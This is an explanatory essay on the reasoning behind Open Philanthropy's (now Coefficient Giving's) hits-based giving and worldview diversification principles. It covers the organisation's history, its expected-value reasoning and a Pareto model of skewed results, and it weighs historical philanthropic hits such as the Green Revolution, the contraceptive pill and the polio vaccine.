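# Hits-based giving and worldview diversification: the reasoning behind Open Philanthropy's bet on AI risk

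## Who gives the money and what the two principles are for

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation. Its staff recommend grants to charities, laboratories, think tanks and campaigns, and most of the money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The grants pay for malaria prevention, housing reform, better conditions on farms, vaccine research and other causes, including work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, the Berkman Klein Center's short profile of the organisation's co-founder, Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of that work since 2015. It defends this spending with hits-based giving and worldview diversification, two ideas about giving that are not specific to AI.

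### GiveWell, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and Good Ventures. GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded, is a charity evaluator. Its staff research which charities save or improve the most lives per dollar and publish the results for donors. Good Ventures is the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy started inside GiveWell as a project called GiveWell Labs and took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017.

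Coefficient Giving and GiveWell still have close ties. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, while GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures also still fund the charities that GiveWell recommends, and Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put their commitments for 2026 through 2028 at $4.5 billion.

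Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for them. Open Philanthropy stated in January 2018 that the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision on the largest question, how to split the capital between different kinds of giving. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion already in the foundation. He and his wife want to give away the vast majority of their fortune in their lifetimes. The largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health, not to AI.

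The organisation divides its work into more than a dozen cause areas. Each is a problem, such as farm animal welfare or biosecurity, that it has decided to fund for years at a time, with a specialist in charge. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes how it chooses them. Staff first make a shallow investigation, interviewing experts and reading background material. If the problem still looks promising, someone writes a full literature review, outlines a strategy and perhaps makes a few exploratory grants. The organisation looks for a leader and commits money for several years only after that, and it holds off if it cannot find the right person. Since 2012 its staff have looked at hundreds of candidates in this way, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms.

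Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because its donors were changing. Its communications director explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) that it had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", that many outsiders thought the two were the same, and that it now wanted to attract other philanthropists. It therefore turned its internal programmes into funds that other donors can join. Donors besides Good Ventures gave more than $100 million in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and more than $200 million in 2025, out of just over $1 billion in all (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026), so Good Ventures still supplied roughly four-fifths of the 2025 total. By May 2026 the total since 2014 had passed $5 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving Launches $200 Million*, a press release for one of the new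 multi-donor funds.

### Malaria nets, hen cages and AI

GiveWell's researchers ask how much good a donation does in a given programme. Arjmand illustrates this in *How We Work 1* with two costs of saving a life, $50,000 and $5,000. The same donation does ten times as much good at the lower cost, which is roughly what GiveWell estimates for its top charities. According to GiveWell (2026), these charities provide preventive malaria medicine, insecticide-treated nets, vitamin A supplements, and cash incentives for parents to have their infants vaccinated. All of these programmes protect people's health in measurable ways, so researchers can compare them, though doing so is hard work.

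A small donor can stop there, but Tuna and Moskovitz have more options. Karnofsky pointed out in a 2017 talk (transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half*) that they can spend decades learning the issues, hire their own staff, and create new organisations or transform existing ones. He described the approach Open Philanthropy was developing for such a donor as in some ways "the opposite philosophy from GiveWell".

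A wider range of options requires comparisons that GiveWell's method was never built for. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) works through one. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets, could prevent the loss of one year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to make companies stop using eggs from caged hens spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one for every cent. The comparison then depends on how much a year of a hen's life is worth relative to a year of a person's, which better data on cages would not settle. If the two are worth the same, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. If the hen's year is worth a hundredth as much, the campaigns still do 100 times as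 much good. If chickens do not suffer in a morally relevant way, the campaigns do no good at all.

AI adds a second difficulty, because the probabilities are unclear as well as the values. Nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant prevented, and the importance of preventing one depends heavily on how much weight the funder gives to people in the distant future. For a related risk, a global catastrophe from bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that formal estimates for each grant are less illuminating, so its staff set intermediate goals and rank proposals largely by judgement.

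Such comparisons matter a lot if the choice of cause is as important as GiveWell's staff came to suspect. In Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection*, a 2012 text about GiveWell Labs, they guessed that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists accomplish comes from their choice of cause. They also thought that existing philanthropists considered this step the least.

### The basic concepts

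A grant's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Open Philanthropy explained this in 2016 with an example of two $1 million grants. The first is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The second will probably fail and do no good, but it has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 such deaths. The first has an expected value of 1 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented, and the second has the same expected value, (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500.

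A risk-neutral funder cares only about expected value, so it has no preference between those two grants. Few investors think this way about their own savings, because a chance of doubling the money does not make up for an equal chance of losing it all. Karnofsky argued that philanthropists have less reason to be cautious, because failing to do any good does not have the outsized consequences of bankruptcy.

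A cause has diminishing returns when each additional dollar does less good than the one before. Karnofsky's rough intuition was that, for causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk at the scale he had in mind, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. If so, the first tenth of the money does half the good, and a dollar from the remaining nine tenths does on average a ninth as much as a dollar from the first. He made an exception for cash transfers to very poor people, where he saw little decline in returns.

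The bar is the minimum expected good per dollar that Coefficient Giving requires of a grant, currently about 2,000x. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* defines the unit of good as the benefit of giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. The organisation assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for a person who earns $500. It values a year of healthy life at 100,000 units. A grant at the bar is expected to produce 2,000 units per dollar, or roughly one healthy year of life for every $50 (100,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50). A near-certain return of 3,000x meets the bar, and so does a 10% chance of 30,000x.

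In one simplified example, a team wants $350,000 to develop a cheap portable scanner that detects lead in paint. The scanner helps only if regulators validate it, use it in countries where lead paint is a serious health risk, and then get the lead out of the paint. The staff estimate a probability for each step, multiply them, and get an expected reduction of 0.16% in the world's burden of lead poisoning. That is worth about 23,000 healthy years, a return of around 6,500x. The grant goes ahead even though any of the steps could fail.

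The bar rises when staff find more outstanding opportunities and falls when there is more money to spend, because the organisation funds the best opportunities first and extra money goes to slightly worse ones. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes the underlying rule as equalising marginal returns, which means the funder should move money between causes until the last dollar does as much good in each. But the rule needs a common unit to compare causes. Coefficient Giving's unit covers human health and income, and the 2,000x figure applies mainly to that side of its work.

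For a cause that the organisation has not yet entered, there may be few grants to put through such a calculation. Its staff therefore judge causes by three proxies for cost-effectiveness, and Coefficient Giving illustrates all three with lead poisoning:

- **Importance** is the number of individuals a problem affects and how deeply it affects them. Lead poisoning causes more than 1.5 million deaths a year by one of the organisation's estimates, and around 1 million by another.
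- **Neglectedness** is how little money and attention the problem gets from others. Philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on lead before Coefficient Giving opened a fund for it in 2024.
- **Tractability** is how far more money could bring progress. After a study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the authorities took action, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

Open Philanthropy now gives significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability than it did at the start. Tractability has proved hard to judge in advance. For instance, the campaign for more housing in American cities looked unpromising when Open Philanthropy first funded it, but it has since won large reforms in New York and California.

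### The two principles and where they come from

Hits-based giving is a principle for choosing grants within a cause. The funder chooses grants by expected value, even when most of them are likely to fail. It expects most of the good to come from a few hits, which are successes large enough to make up for many failed grants.

Worldview diversification means putting significant money behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal amounts. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs about values, facts and method that favours a certain kind of giving, such as the belief that effects on the long-term future matter most. The funder uses this principle to decide how to divide money between causes.

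Hits-based giving affects whether a funder backs an AI research group that will probably find nothing useful, while worldview diversification affects how much money there is for AI research groups overall. The two principles overlap somewhat, because a funder willing to bet on unproven and unpopular ideas will also enter causes that a more cautious one would avoid, and AI risk was such a cause in 2015.

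The second principle, worldview diversification, no longer governs all of the money. A donor who joins the lead-exposure fund has already picked a cause. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy warned that it was "increasingly incorrect" to picture it as a single funder that makes decisions from the top down, because its partners' dollars come with their own preferences and limits. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* accordingly applies the principle only to large sums that must be allocated across causes, and accepts that smaller donors, or donors with firmer convictions, may sensibly stay within one area. Most of Good Ventures' money still has to be allocated across causes.

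Karnofsky wrote all the founding texts. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky 2016) set out the first principle on 4 April 2016, and his essay on worldview diversification followed on 13 December. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky 2018), published in January 2018, turned the second principle into a tentative plan for dividing the capital into buckets, each with its own standard. Coefficient Giving now presents both principles on unsigned, undated pages, *Hits-Based Giving* and a companion on worldviews. These pages draw on the 2016 essays and replace them as the current statement of policy, though the essays explain the reasoning more fully.

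Holden Karnofsky, who wrote both principles, no longer works at the organisation. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, announced the departure on 29 April 2024 in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024). He credited Karnofsky with both principles and with leading the organisation to put much more weight on global catastrophic risks than it had at first. In January 2025 Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that he works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's protocols for managing the risks of powerful models.

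## What hits-based giving says

A hits-based funder ranks grants by expected value, however likely they are to fail. Open Philanthropy gives the example of two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. These tie, because each prevents 500 deaths in expectation. If the chance were 11%, the risky grant would prevent 550 deaths in expectation, and the funder should prefer it. At 9% the figure would be 450, and the funder should choose the certain grant. To match a certain grant of the same cost, a grant that succeeds with probability p and otherwise does nothing must do at least 1/p times as much good when it succeeds. This is 10 times as much at 10% and 100 times as much at 1%.

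Karnofsky's 2016 essay combined this rule with a guess that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail, with a few hits making up for the failures. Someone who accepted the rule but rejected the guess could end up making mostly safe grants. Karnofsky was tentative about the guess. In a December 2017 talk, which GiveWell (2018) transcribed, he told donors that Open Philanthropy had not established, and might never establish, that hits-based giving does more good than GiveWell's kind.

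### What people confuse it with

Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to work more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough, a position that is easy to mistake for a taste for risk. He was describing what the organisation would consider, not predicting how its whole portfolio would turn out. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, an outside proposal to count the successes, turned his statement into a framework in which 90% of grants have zero impact. His own illustrations may have encouraged this misreading. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, he imagined ten long shots that produce "nine miserable failures, one huge hit". Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to have no impact, many to perform about as well as predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good.

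Berger, its chief executive, has also changed his mind about how risky the best grants are. He wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, after the renaming, that he had first expected them to cluster at two extremes, well-studied health programmes and long shots. Grants in the middle seemed to combine some risk and slow feedback with too little upside. He now thinks policy advocacy and scientific research, which often fall in the middle, can compete with the best health charities. His evidence is other funders' record in global health research and his own organisation's results in housing policy.

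A grant's size also doesn't determine whether it is a hit. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick wrote a $40,000 cheque for the research that led to the contraceptive pill. By contrast, Good Ventures gave $75 million in 2017 to GiveWell's well-tested charities, according to the talk that GiveWell transcribed.

Hits-based giving still requires reasons. By 2018, Open Philanthropy's staff had to write an internal case for each ordinary grant, explaining what was special about it, how and when they would know whether it was working, and the best argument against it. They also attached numerical probabilities to their predictions. The case for such a grant may still not persuade a sceptical stranger. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that much of the most valuable information concerns who in a field is good at their job. People share this information only with those they trust, and some of it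 is impossible to write down.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for hits-based giving has four premises:

1. A philanthropist should maximise expected value.
2. Results are highly skewed, so a few grants do far more good than most of the others.
3. Nobody can reliably identify those grants in advance.
4. Philanthropists can bear failures that governments and companies cannot.

The first premise rules out paying extra for certainty. The second, which Karnofsky supported with historical successes and a comparison with venture capital, means that one success can make up for many failures. The third explains why failures happen. If staff could recognise the winners beforehand, they would fund only those, and any failed grant would be a mistake.

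But the argument fails if the third premise is taken too far. If nobody could tell anything about a project's prospects, a lottery would choose grants just as well as specialists would. Karnofsky called hits rare and probably hard to predict, but he believed that some high-risk projects are much more promising than others. All his advice on choosing grants depends on that belief. He admitted that he knew too little about the philanthropists behind past hits to say much with confidence.

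The fourth premise explains why good long shots should still be available. Governments and investors have more money than philanthropists, but governments have to justify themselves to voters and companies have to make a profit, so ideas that are unproven, take decades or appeal to few people get too little funding. Berger made a similar argument in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He said being weird is a drawback, but that philanthropy is the right source of money for a cause that has a strong ethical argument but no majority of voters or market behind it.

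A project may lack funding because others looked at it and saw that it was bad. Karnofsky himself warned that a funder with a superficial understanding of a field will be systematically drawn to projects that others turned down for good reasons. The fourth premise therefore helps only a funder who can tell these projects from ones that others overlooked.

### The rules that follow

Karnofsky judged rules of giving by asking whether they would discourage the best grant imaginable. If a rule would systematically exclude the biggest hits, he set it aside, even if he thought it sound for other decisions. He rejected seven rules on this basis, four of which concern the choice of projects:

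- **Require strong evidence.** Good evidence usually takes a sustained and well-funded effort, so an idea that has it is probably no longer neglected. Attempts to influence policy or science are also hard to test in ways that predict success.
- **Seek a high probability of success.** A funder usually needs strong evidence before it can justifiably be confident of a large effect, so this rule leads back to the previous one.
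- **Defer to experts and conventional wisdom.** Early work that changes expert opinion is a strong candidate for a hit. Karnofsky still wanted to know what experts thought, and he considered it a bad sign if none agreed. Where they were divided, he was willing to take a side.
- **Avoid controversy.** Many hits come from changing social norms or the minds of decision-makers, and organised groups will often resist. Karnofsky accepted that two sides can waste money cancelling each other out. He saw this as a reason to prefer GiveWell's charities, but one to set aside when aiming for hits.

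This way of testing rules counts the hits a rule would have blocked but ignores the bad projects it would also have blocked. A funder who cares about expected value should ask whether the projects a rule excludes would, on average, have been worth their cost. A demand for strong evidence might exclude one great success and still be worth keeping if it also excluded enough expensive failures.

Karnofsky's positive advice starts with deep knowledge. Staff should know a field's issues, literature and people, or build a trusting relationship with someone who does. They should also know the other funders, and hesitate over any project that would suit one of them, because that funder may be about to pay for it anyway or may have declined it for good reasons.

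Karnofsky also wanted as few people as possible to make decisions, arguing that a compromise among many perspectives tends to be defensible but is unlikely to have an extraordinary upside. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner described how Open Philanthropy applied this from 2017 through its 50/40/10 rule. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of the grantmaking by each programme officer, the specialist in charge of a cause. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. Karnofsky gave the example of a group that organises people in Florida to demand criminal justice reform. He could see why such work might matter without knowing whether these were the right people to do it. The last 10% was discretionary, so the officer sent a short email and the grant went ahead after 24 hours unless someone saw a serious problem.

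This arrangement moves much of the risk from choosing grants to choosing staff. Karnofsky worried that specialists would keep funding the approach they already knew. He also worried that nobody would tell officers the truth, since almost everyone who advises a funder hopes for money from it.

The same reasoning led him to favour funding strong leaders, with few or no strings attached, over paying unremarkable organisations to carry out a plan that the funder liked, because the people closest to the work know most about it. There were exceptions, such as when an animal charity worked on both endangered species and farm animals and Open Philanthropy might require it to spend the money on farm animals.

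Finally, Karnofsky recommended looking at the best and worst plausible cases when staff could not put a probability on every outcome. The best case shows how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its goals, and the worst shows how much damage it could do if it were misguided, which indicates how cautious to be. The best case alone can mislead because it leaves out the odds. A project that might save 50,000 lives looks ten times as good as one that might save 5,000, but if their chances of success are 1% and 10%, each would save 500 lives on average. Karnofsky defended the approach by arguing that goals often turn out to be far more achievable than they first appear.

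### How the principle has changed since 2016

Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, listed a new explainer on hits-based giving among the highlights of the month the organisation changed its name. The explainer keeps the two $1 million grants and the main arguments of the 2016 essay. Much of the rest is different, and Coefficient Giving does not explain why.

| Point | Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Coefficient Giving, current |
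|---|---|---|
| Uncertain estimates | Exact figures are often impossible, but the concept is still useful | Estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic |
| Failed grants | A few enormous successes compensate for them | They can also have real costs |
| Evidence | No need for strong evidence | No need for strong evidence, but clear goals and legible outputs |
| Grantees | Strong leaders with few strings | People and teams with strong track records |
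| Overconfidence | Accept the appearance of it, and some real risk | Forecast the odds of success and track the forecasts |
| Controversy | Do not avoid it | Fund "weird" ideas, with no separate rule on controversy |

In its largest concession, Coefficient Giving now accepts that uncertainty about the odds can be a practical reason to favour the safer option, even when the riskier one looks better in theory. A sceptic would say that the odds behind a long shot are guesses, and that a funder who picks the most attractive guesses will pick many that are too high. Suppose staff put the chance of preventing 5,000 deaths at 10% when it is really 5%. The expected value drops from 500 deaths prevented to 250, half of what the certain grant achieves. A funder who corrects for this optimism can still be risk-neutral, because it is still trying to maximise expected value, using a lower estimate. But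 Coefficient Giving does not say how large the correction should be, so its staff have to judge how much higher a long shot's estimated value should be before they choose it over a safer grant.

By counting the harm failed bets can do, Coefficient Giving also concedes that its example favours the risky grant too much, because it assumes that failure accomplishes nothing. It warns that a badly run advocacy campaign might set back a policy goal. If the long shot also had a 5% chance of causing 2,000 deaths, its expected value would fall from 500 deaths prevented to 400. In 2018 Karnofsky gave a historical example, drawing on a colleague's study of how philanthropists build academic fields. Promoters of nanotechnology had created media hype without strong ties to scientists, which made the subject harder to pursue in universities. He believed the same had happened with cryonics (freezing bodies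 in the hope of later revival). The 2016 advice about worst cases already covered this sort of harm, but Coefficient Giving now also treats it as a reason to lean towards safer grants.

Requiring clear goals and legible outputs addresses the complaint that a hits-based funder can excuse any result. Coefficient Giving tries to fund only grantees whose outputs it can recognise, and turns a project down if it is unsure what success would look like. Open Philanthropy had sounded more relaxed in *An Update to How We’re Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, where Davis (2018) reported that closely tracking individual grants was not very informative. She wrote that for most grants, especially in advocacy and in building new fields, staff did not expect to see clear effects during the life of the grant on what they cared about most.

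The two positions are closer than they look, because a grantee can produce what it promised without achieving the intended outcome. One early grant helped a biodefence panel produce a report with 33 recommendations. The recommendations are easy to count, but it is much harder to know whether they made the country safer. Coefficient Giving says that it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, and that most of the proposed government funding never came through. A funder can therefore hold grantees to their outputs and still tolerate failure to achieve the intended outcomes. This approach probably disadvantages open-ended work, where nobody can yet describe success.

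The essay *Most donors get risk wrong* distinguishes project risk, which comes from an unproven intervention, from team risk, which comes from people who have not executed before. Coefficient Giving accepts project risk but tries to reduce team risk by looking for people with excellent track records, even when their approach is unproven. This is a smaller change than it might seem. Toner wrote that the work itself needed no strong track record, but she also found grants especially compelling when the person or organisation stood out as competent.

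Coefficient Giving has added forecasting to its statement of the principle, though staff were already making numerical predictions by 2017. Davis described how they scored these predictions when a grant came up for renewal. By adding forecasting, the organisation accepts that a funder who moves quickly and without consensus needs some check on its own confidence.

### Telling a bold funder from an arrogant one

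Karnofsky expected outsiders to find hits-based giving arrogant. He pictured the ideal hit as an important idea that most people doubt and that has little clear evidence behind it, so funding it would look to outsiders like a poor decision based on speculation. He conceded that the outsiders might be right, because there would be a real risk that the staff were overconfident and underinformed, however hard they tried to consider other views.

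Karnofsky argued that hits-based funders differ from arrogant people in how they behave. Arrogant people are certain that they are right, jump to conclusions and imply that work on other causes is unimportant. Hits-based funders can be excited about an idea and open about their doubts, and good ones work hard to understand the case against their ideas. He thought arrogance did the most damage when people believed that the ends justified the means. In his view, hits-based giving might excuse a large bet on a controversial idea, but not deception, coercion or other breaches of everyday ethics.

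Outsiders can apply part of this test by checking whether an organisation admits doubt, as Karnofsky did when he said that hits-based giving might be no better than GiveWell's approach. Deception and coercion are harder to see, though the people affected can report them.

It is much harder to check whether the staff are well informed. In a later post on openness, Open Philanthropy announced that it had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Karnofsky wrote that he had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about the case for working on AI risk, and that they still gave only a broad outline. The full reasoning drew on many conversations with experts. Readers of those posts could judge whether the argument made sense, but not whether Karnofsky had fairly weighed what the experts told him.

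If a brilliant early bet and a foolish one both look like speculation to most people, outside criticism does little to distinguish them. A funder's good conduct isn't enough to show that a bet is sound either, because a candid, diligent and honest funder could still greatly overestimate the odds of success. A record of the funder's forecasts is better evidence of how well it judges those odds, provided outsiders can see it.

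Karnofsky aimed to share the main pros and cons of a decision, its key premises and the process behind it, along with what readers could do to reach a confident view of their own. He did not promise that outsiders could judge the decision from the published material. This approach suits a large philanthropist with time to investigate, but he told the smaller donors at the 2017 event that they would largely have to decide, on limited information, whether they trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement.

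## How unequal the results of giving are

Hits-based giving works only if a few grants do far more good than most of the others. As evidence, Karnofsky cited historical successes and a comparison with venture capital, but neither his 2016 essay nor the page that replaced it gives figures for how results are distributed across a whole portfolio.

### A skewed distribution in numbers

The Pareto distribution is a common model of very unequal results, and economists often use it for wealth. In this model, every result is at least some minimum m, and the chance that a result exceeds x is (m/x)^a. The exponent a controls how fast large results become rare. Doubling x divides the chance by 4 when a is 2, but only by about 2.3 when a is 1.2.

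If the exponent a is above 1, the top fraction q of results accounts for a share q^((a−1)/a) of the total. The top 10% therefore accounts for about 68% of the total when a is 1.2 (0.1^(0.2/1.2)) and about 32% when a is 2 (0.1^(1/2)).

| Exponent a | Share held by the top 10% | Share held by the top 1% | Average result ÷ median result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 68% | 46% | 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 1.9 |
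| 2 | 32% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 22% | 5% | 1.2 |

The last column matters most for a funder choosing between long shots and safe grants. A funder who backs many long shots gets roughly their average result, which the hits pull above the median. Suppose the best safe grant does twice as much good as the median long shot. With an exponent of 1.2, the average long shot does 3.4 times as much good as the median one, so backing long shots does more good than the safe grant. With an exponent of 2, the average long shot does only 1.4 times as much good as the median one, so the safe grant is better.

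A funder who correctly estimates the average good done per grant may still not achieve it. The chance that 20 randomly chosen grants include at least one from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. For 100 grants it is 63%. When the top 1% accounts for 46% of the good, most small portfolios will do worse than average.

### Wheat, rice and the Rockefeller Foundation

Karnofsky's first example was the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. In 1941 the Rockefeller Foundation sent three agriculture professors to tour Mexico, and two years later it set up a research programme there with the Mexican government. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the programme's staff tested more than 800 local varieties of corn, crossed the best ones and distributed the seed, and by 1948 Mexico grew enough corn for itself. Norman Borlaug, a plant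 pathologist, bred wheat that could withstand the fungus stem rust. He halved the time this took by moving seed between two regions with different growing seasons. Mexico became self-sufficient in wheat in 1956.

The Mexican programme followed an expert survey and had results within five years, so it poorly fits Karnofsky's description of his examples as major risks that nobody had clear reason to expect to succeed. The later spread of its dwarf wheat to Asia was much harder to foresee. India imported 18,000 tons of the seed in 1966, according to the University of Michigan's *Borlaug Wheat and the Green Revolution*.

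*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) gives the best estimate of the Green Revolution's effects. Improved varieties of different crops arrived at different dates, so the paper compares yields of crops that had them with yields of crops that did not, across 90 developing countries. The new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. The paper estimates that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in these countries would have been 17% lower in 2010, and the world would have lost about $83 trillion in output by then.

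The Rockefeller Foundation can't claim all of that, because the Ford Foundation and several national aid agencies also paid for the two research centres that bred the new rice, wheat and maize. But the total is so large that how the credit is split hardly matters to the argument. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit for 1% of a ten-year acceleration, its share is still $830 billion.

The evidence is much weaker for the popular claim, quoted by Karnofsky and repeated by Coefficient Giving, that the Green Revolution saved a billion people from starvation. Glenn Davis Stone, author of *The Agricultural Dilemma*, argues in The Conversation that India imported wheat in the 1960s because of its government's choices, and that its wheat boom came mainly from higher guaranteed prices. Farmers planted more wheat and less of other crops, so total grain output only returned to its earlier growth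 rate. Gollin and his co-authors also give the claim little support. They find that delaying the Green Revolution would have left the developing world with 223 million more people, because it lowered birth rates.

Stone's evidence counts against the story of a rescue from famine. It counts less against the estimate of higher yields, because Gollin and colleagues separate the effect of better seed from the effect of farmers switching crops, and their study covers far more than India.

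Historians give the foundations a lot of credit for the change, but less credit for their intentions. Perkins (2016), in *The Green Revolution, Energy, and Philanthropy*, credits the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations with a key role in developing and spreading the new varieties. Harwood (2016), in *Was the Green Revolution a Humanitarian Undertaking?*, argues that the planners wanted spectacular yields and were not trying to grow as much food as possible. They concentrated fertiliser and irrigation on promising districts, although Indian economists had calculated that spreading fertiliser thinly would produce more. In a separate policy paper, Harwood concludes that the Green Revolution largely failed to relieve rural poverty. If he is right, the foundations' giving had a large effect but could have achieved more.

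### McCormick and the pill

Katharine McCormick gained control of her late husband's fortune in 1947 and wanted a contraceptive that women could use without relying on men. In June 1953 the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger took her to meet the biologist Gregory Pincus, and McCormick wrote him the $40,000 cheque that began the project. She then gave $150,000 to $180,000 a year, and more than $2 million in all, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. Sanger had suggested spreading the money among several universities, but PBS's *Katharine Dexter McCormick (1875-1967)* reports that McCormick refused, moved across the country to watch over the work and kept pressing the researchers to go faster. Such close supervision does not fit well with the advice to attach few strings, though she did follow the advice to back exceptional people.

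American regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in June 1960. By its fortieth anniversary, nearly 200 million women had taken some version of it, according to *Women's Trials* (Junod and Marks, 2002). McCormick's $2 million comes to about one cent per woman.

Jonathan Eig, who has written about McCormick's role, credits her with funding the entire project when no company, university or government agency would. He told Little (2014), in *Delivering "The Pill" Wasn't Easy*, that the pill might never have been developed without McCormick, Sanger, Pincus and the gynaecologist John Rock. He added that even a delay of six months or a year could have prevented it, because regulators became much stricter after thalidomide caused severe deformities in babies.

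Without McCormick, the pill would more likely have arrived several years later than never. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* recounts that Pincus's team screened nearly 200 compounds, and that the three most promising came from the drug companies Syntex and Searle. Rock was already using hormones to stop ovulation in infertile patients, and Searle later took the drug through approval, with twenty volumes of clinical data. McCormick paid for the step nobody else would fund, turning existing hormones into a contraceptive and testing it on women. Even if she only brought the pill forward by several years, that would be an enormous return on $2 million.

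The project also had victims. Pincus and Rock tested the hormones on patients in an asylum and on poor women in Puerto Rico, and Eig says the women did not always know the drug was experimental. Judging the hit only by its effects on later users leaves these women out.

### Polio and the conservative lawyers

Coefficient Giving's current list of hits keeps the first two cases and adds the March of Dimes, the charity that paid for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Franklin Roosevelt, a polio patient, founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Nearly two million children took part in the trial that began in 1954, and the vaccine gave 80–90% protection, according to *Fool's-gold science*. Paralytic cases in the United States peaked at more than 21,000 in 1952 and fell rapidly once vaccines arrived.

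The charity deserves much of the credit. In 1953 it spent 25 times as much on polio as the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. It also funded rival methods. Salk used killed virus, while Albert Sabin used weakened live virus. Sabin received around $1.5 million from the charity between 1952 and 1961, according to UC Libraries' *The Albert B. Sabin Digitization Project* (2011). Both vaccines worked, and both drew on the discovery that the virus would grow in tissue cultures, for which John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins won the 1954 Nobel Prize.

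Polio doesn't fit Coefficient Giving's description of its hits as cases where relatively modest funding led to dramatic change. The March of Dimes had an annual budget above $50 million in 1953, supplied by millions of ordinary people. Its success is good evidence that philanthropy can pay for a breakthrough, but because the cause was popular and well funded, it is weak evidence for seeking out neglected and unpopular ideas.

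The 2016 essay used a different example here. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, the political scientist Steven Teles argued that conservative donors spent heavily on long-term goals whose success they could not predict. For example, they paid for university programmes in the economic analysis of law and for the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers and students. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of his conclusion, the donors profoundly changed how the legal profession operates and raised the intellectual standing of conservatism.

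Whether that was good depends on the reader's politics. Karnofsky noted that he had chosen his examples for the size of their effects, not for whether they were good. The examples therefore support his argument less well, because harm lowers expected value. If large effects are as likely to be bad as good, very unequal results give a funder no reason to take risks.

### The failures that nobody lists

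People remember the donors who succeeded, so a list of famous hits is little help in estimating the odds of getting one. This survivorship bias matters because whether long shots do more good than safe grants depends on those odds. If a hit does 100 times as much good as a safe grant of the same size, long shots do twice as much good on average when one in 50 succeeds, but only a tenth as much when one in 1,000 does.

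Karnofsky raised the problem in a footnote and replied briefly that his examples did not come from a huge pool, because each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in the issue even before making the gift.

The reply addresses only the worry that thousands of equally prominent donors tried and failed, in which case a handful of successes would mean very little. There probably were not thousands. But a donor makes many grants, and the odds that matter are per grant or per dollar. McCormick gave to schizophrenia research for years before she turned to contraception, and that research is part of her portfolio even though nobody includes it among the great hits of philanthropy.

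Karnofsky's short lists also start from issues where something momentous happened. A fair count would include prominent donors on issues where nothing momentous happened, as well as failures within the successful fields. Two experimental polio vaccines failed in trials in the 1930s, according to *Pearl Kendrick, Grace Eldering, and the Pertussis Vaccine*. In the early 1950s, researchers enrolled more than 55,000 children to test whether gamma globulin, a component of blood, prevented paralysis. Mawdsley (2017) reports in *The clinical trials on gamma globulin for polio* that they struggled to keep control of the experiment and then concealed the extent of its problems.

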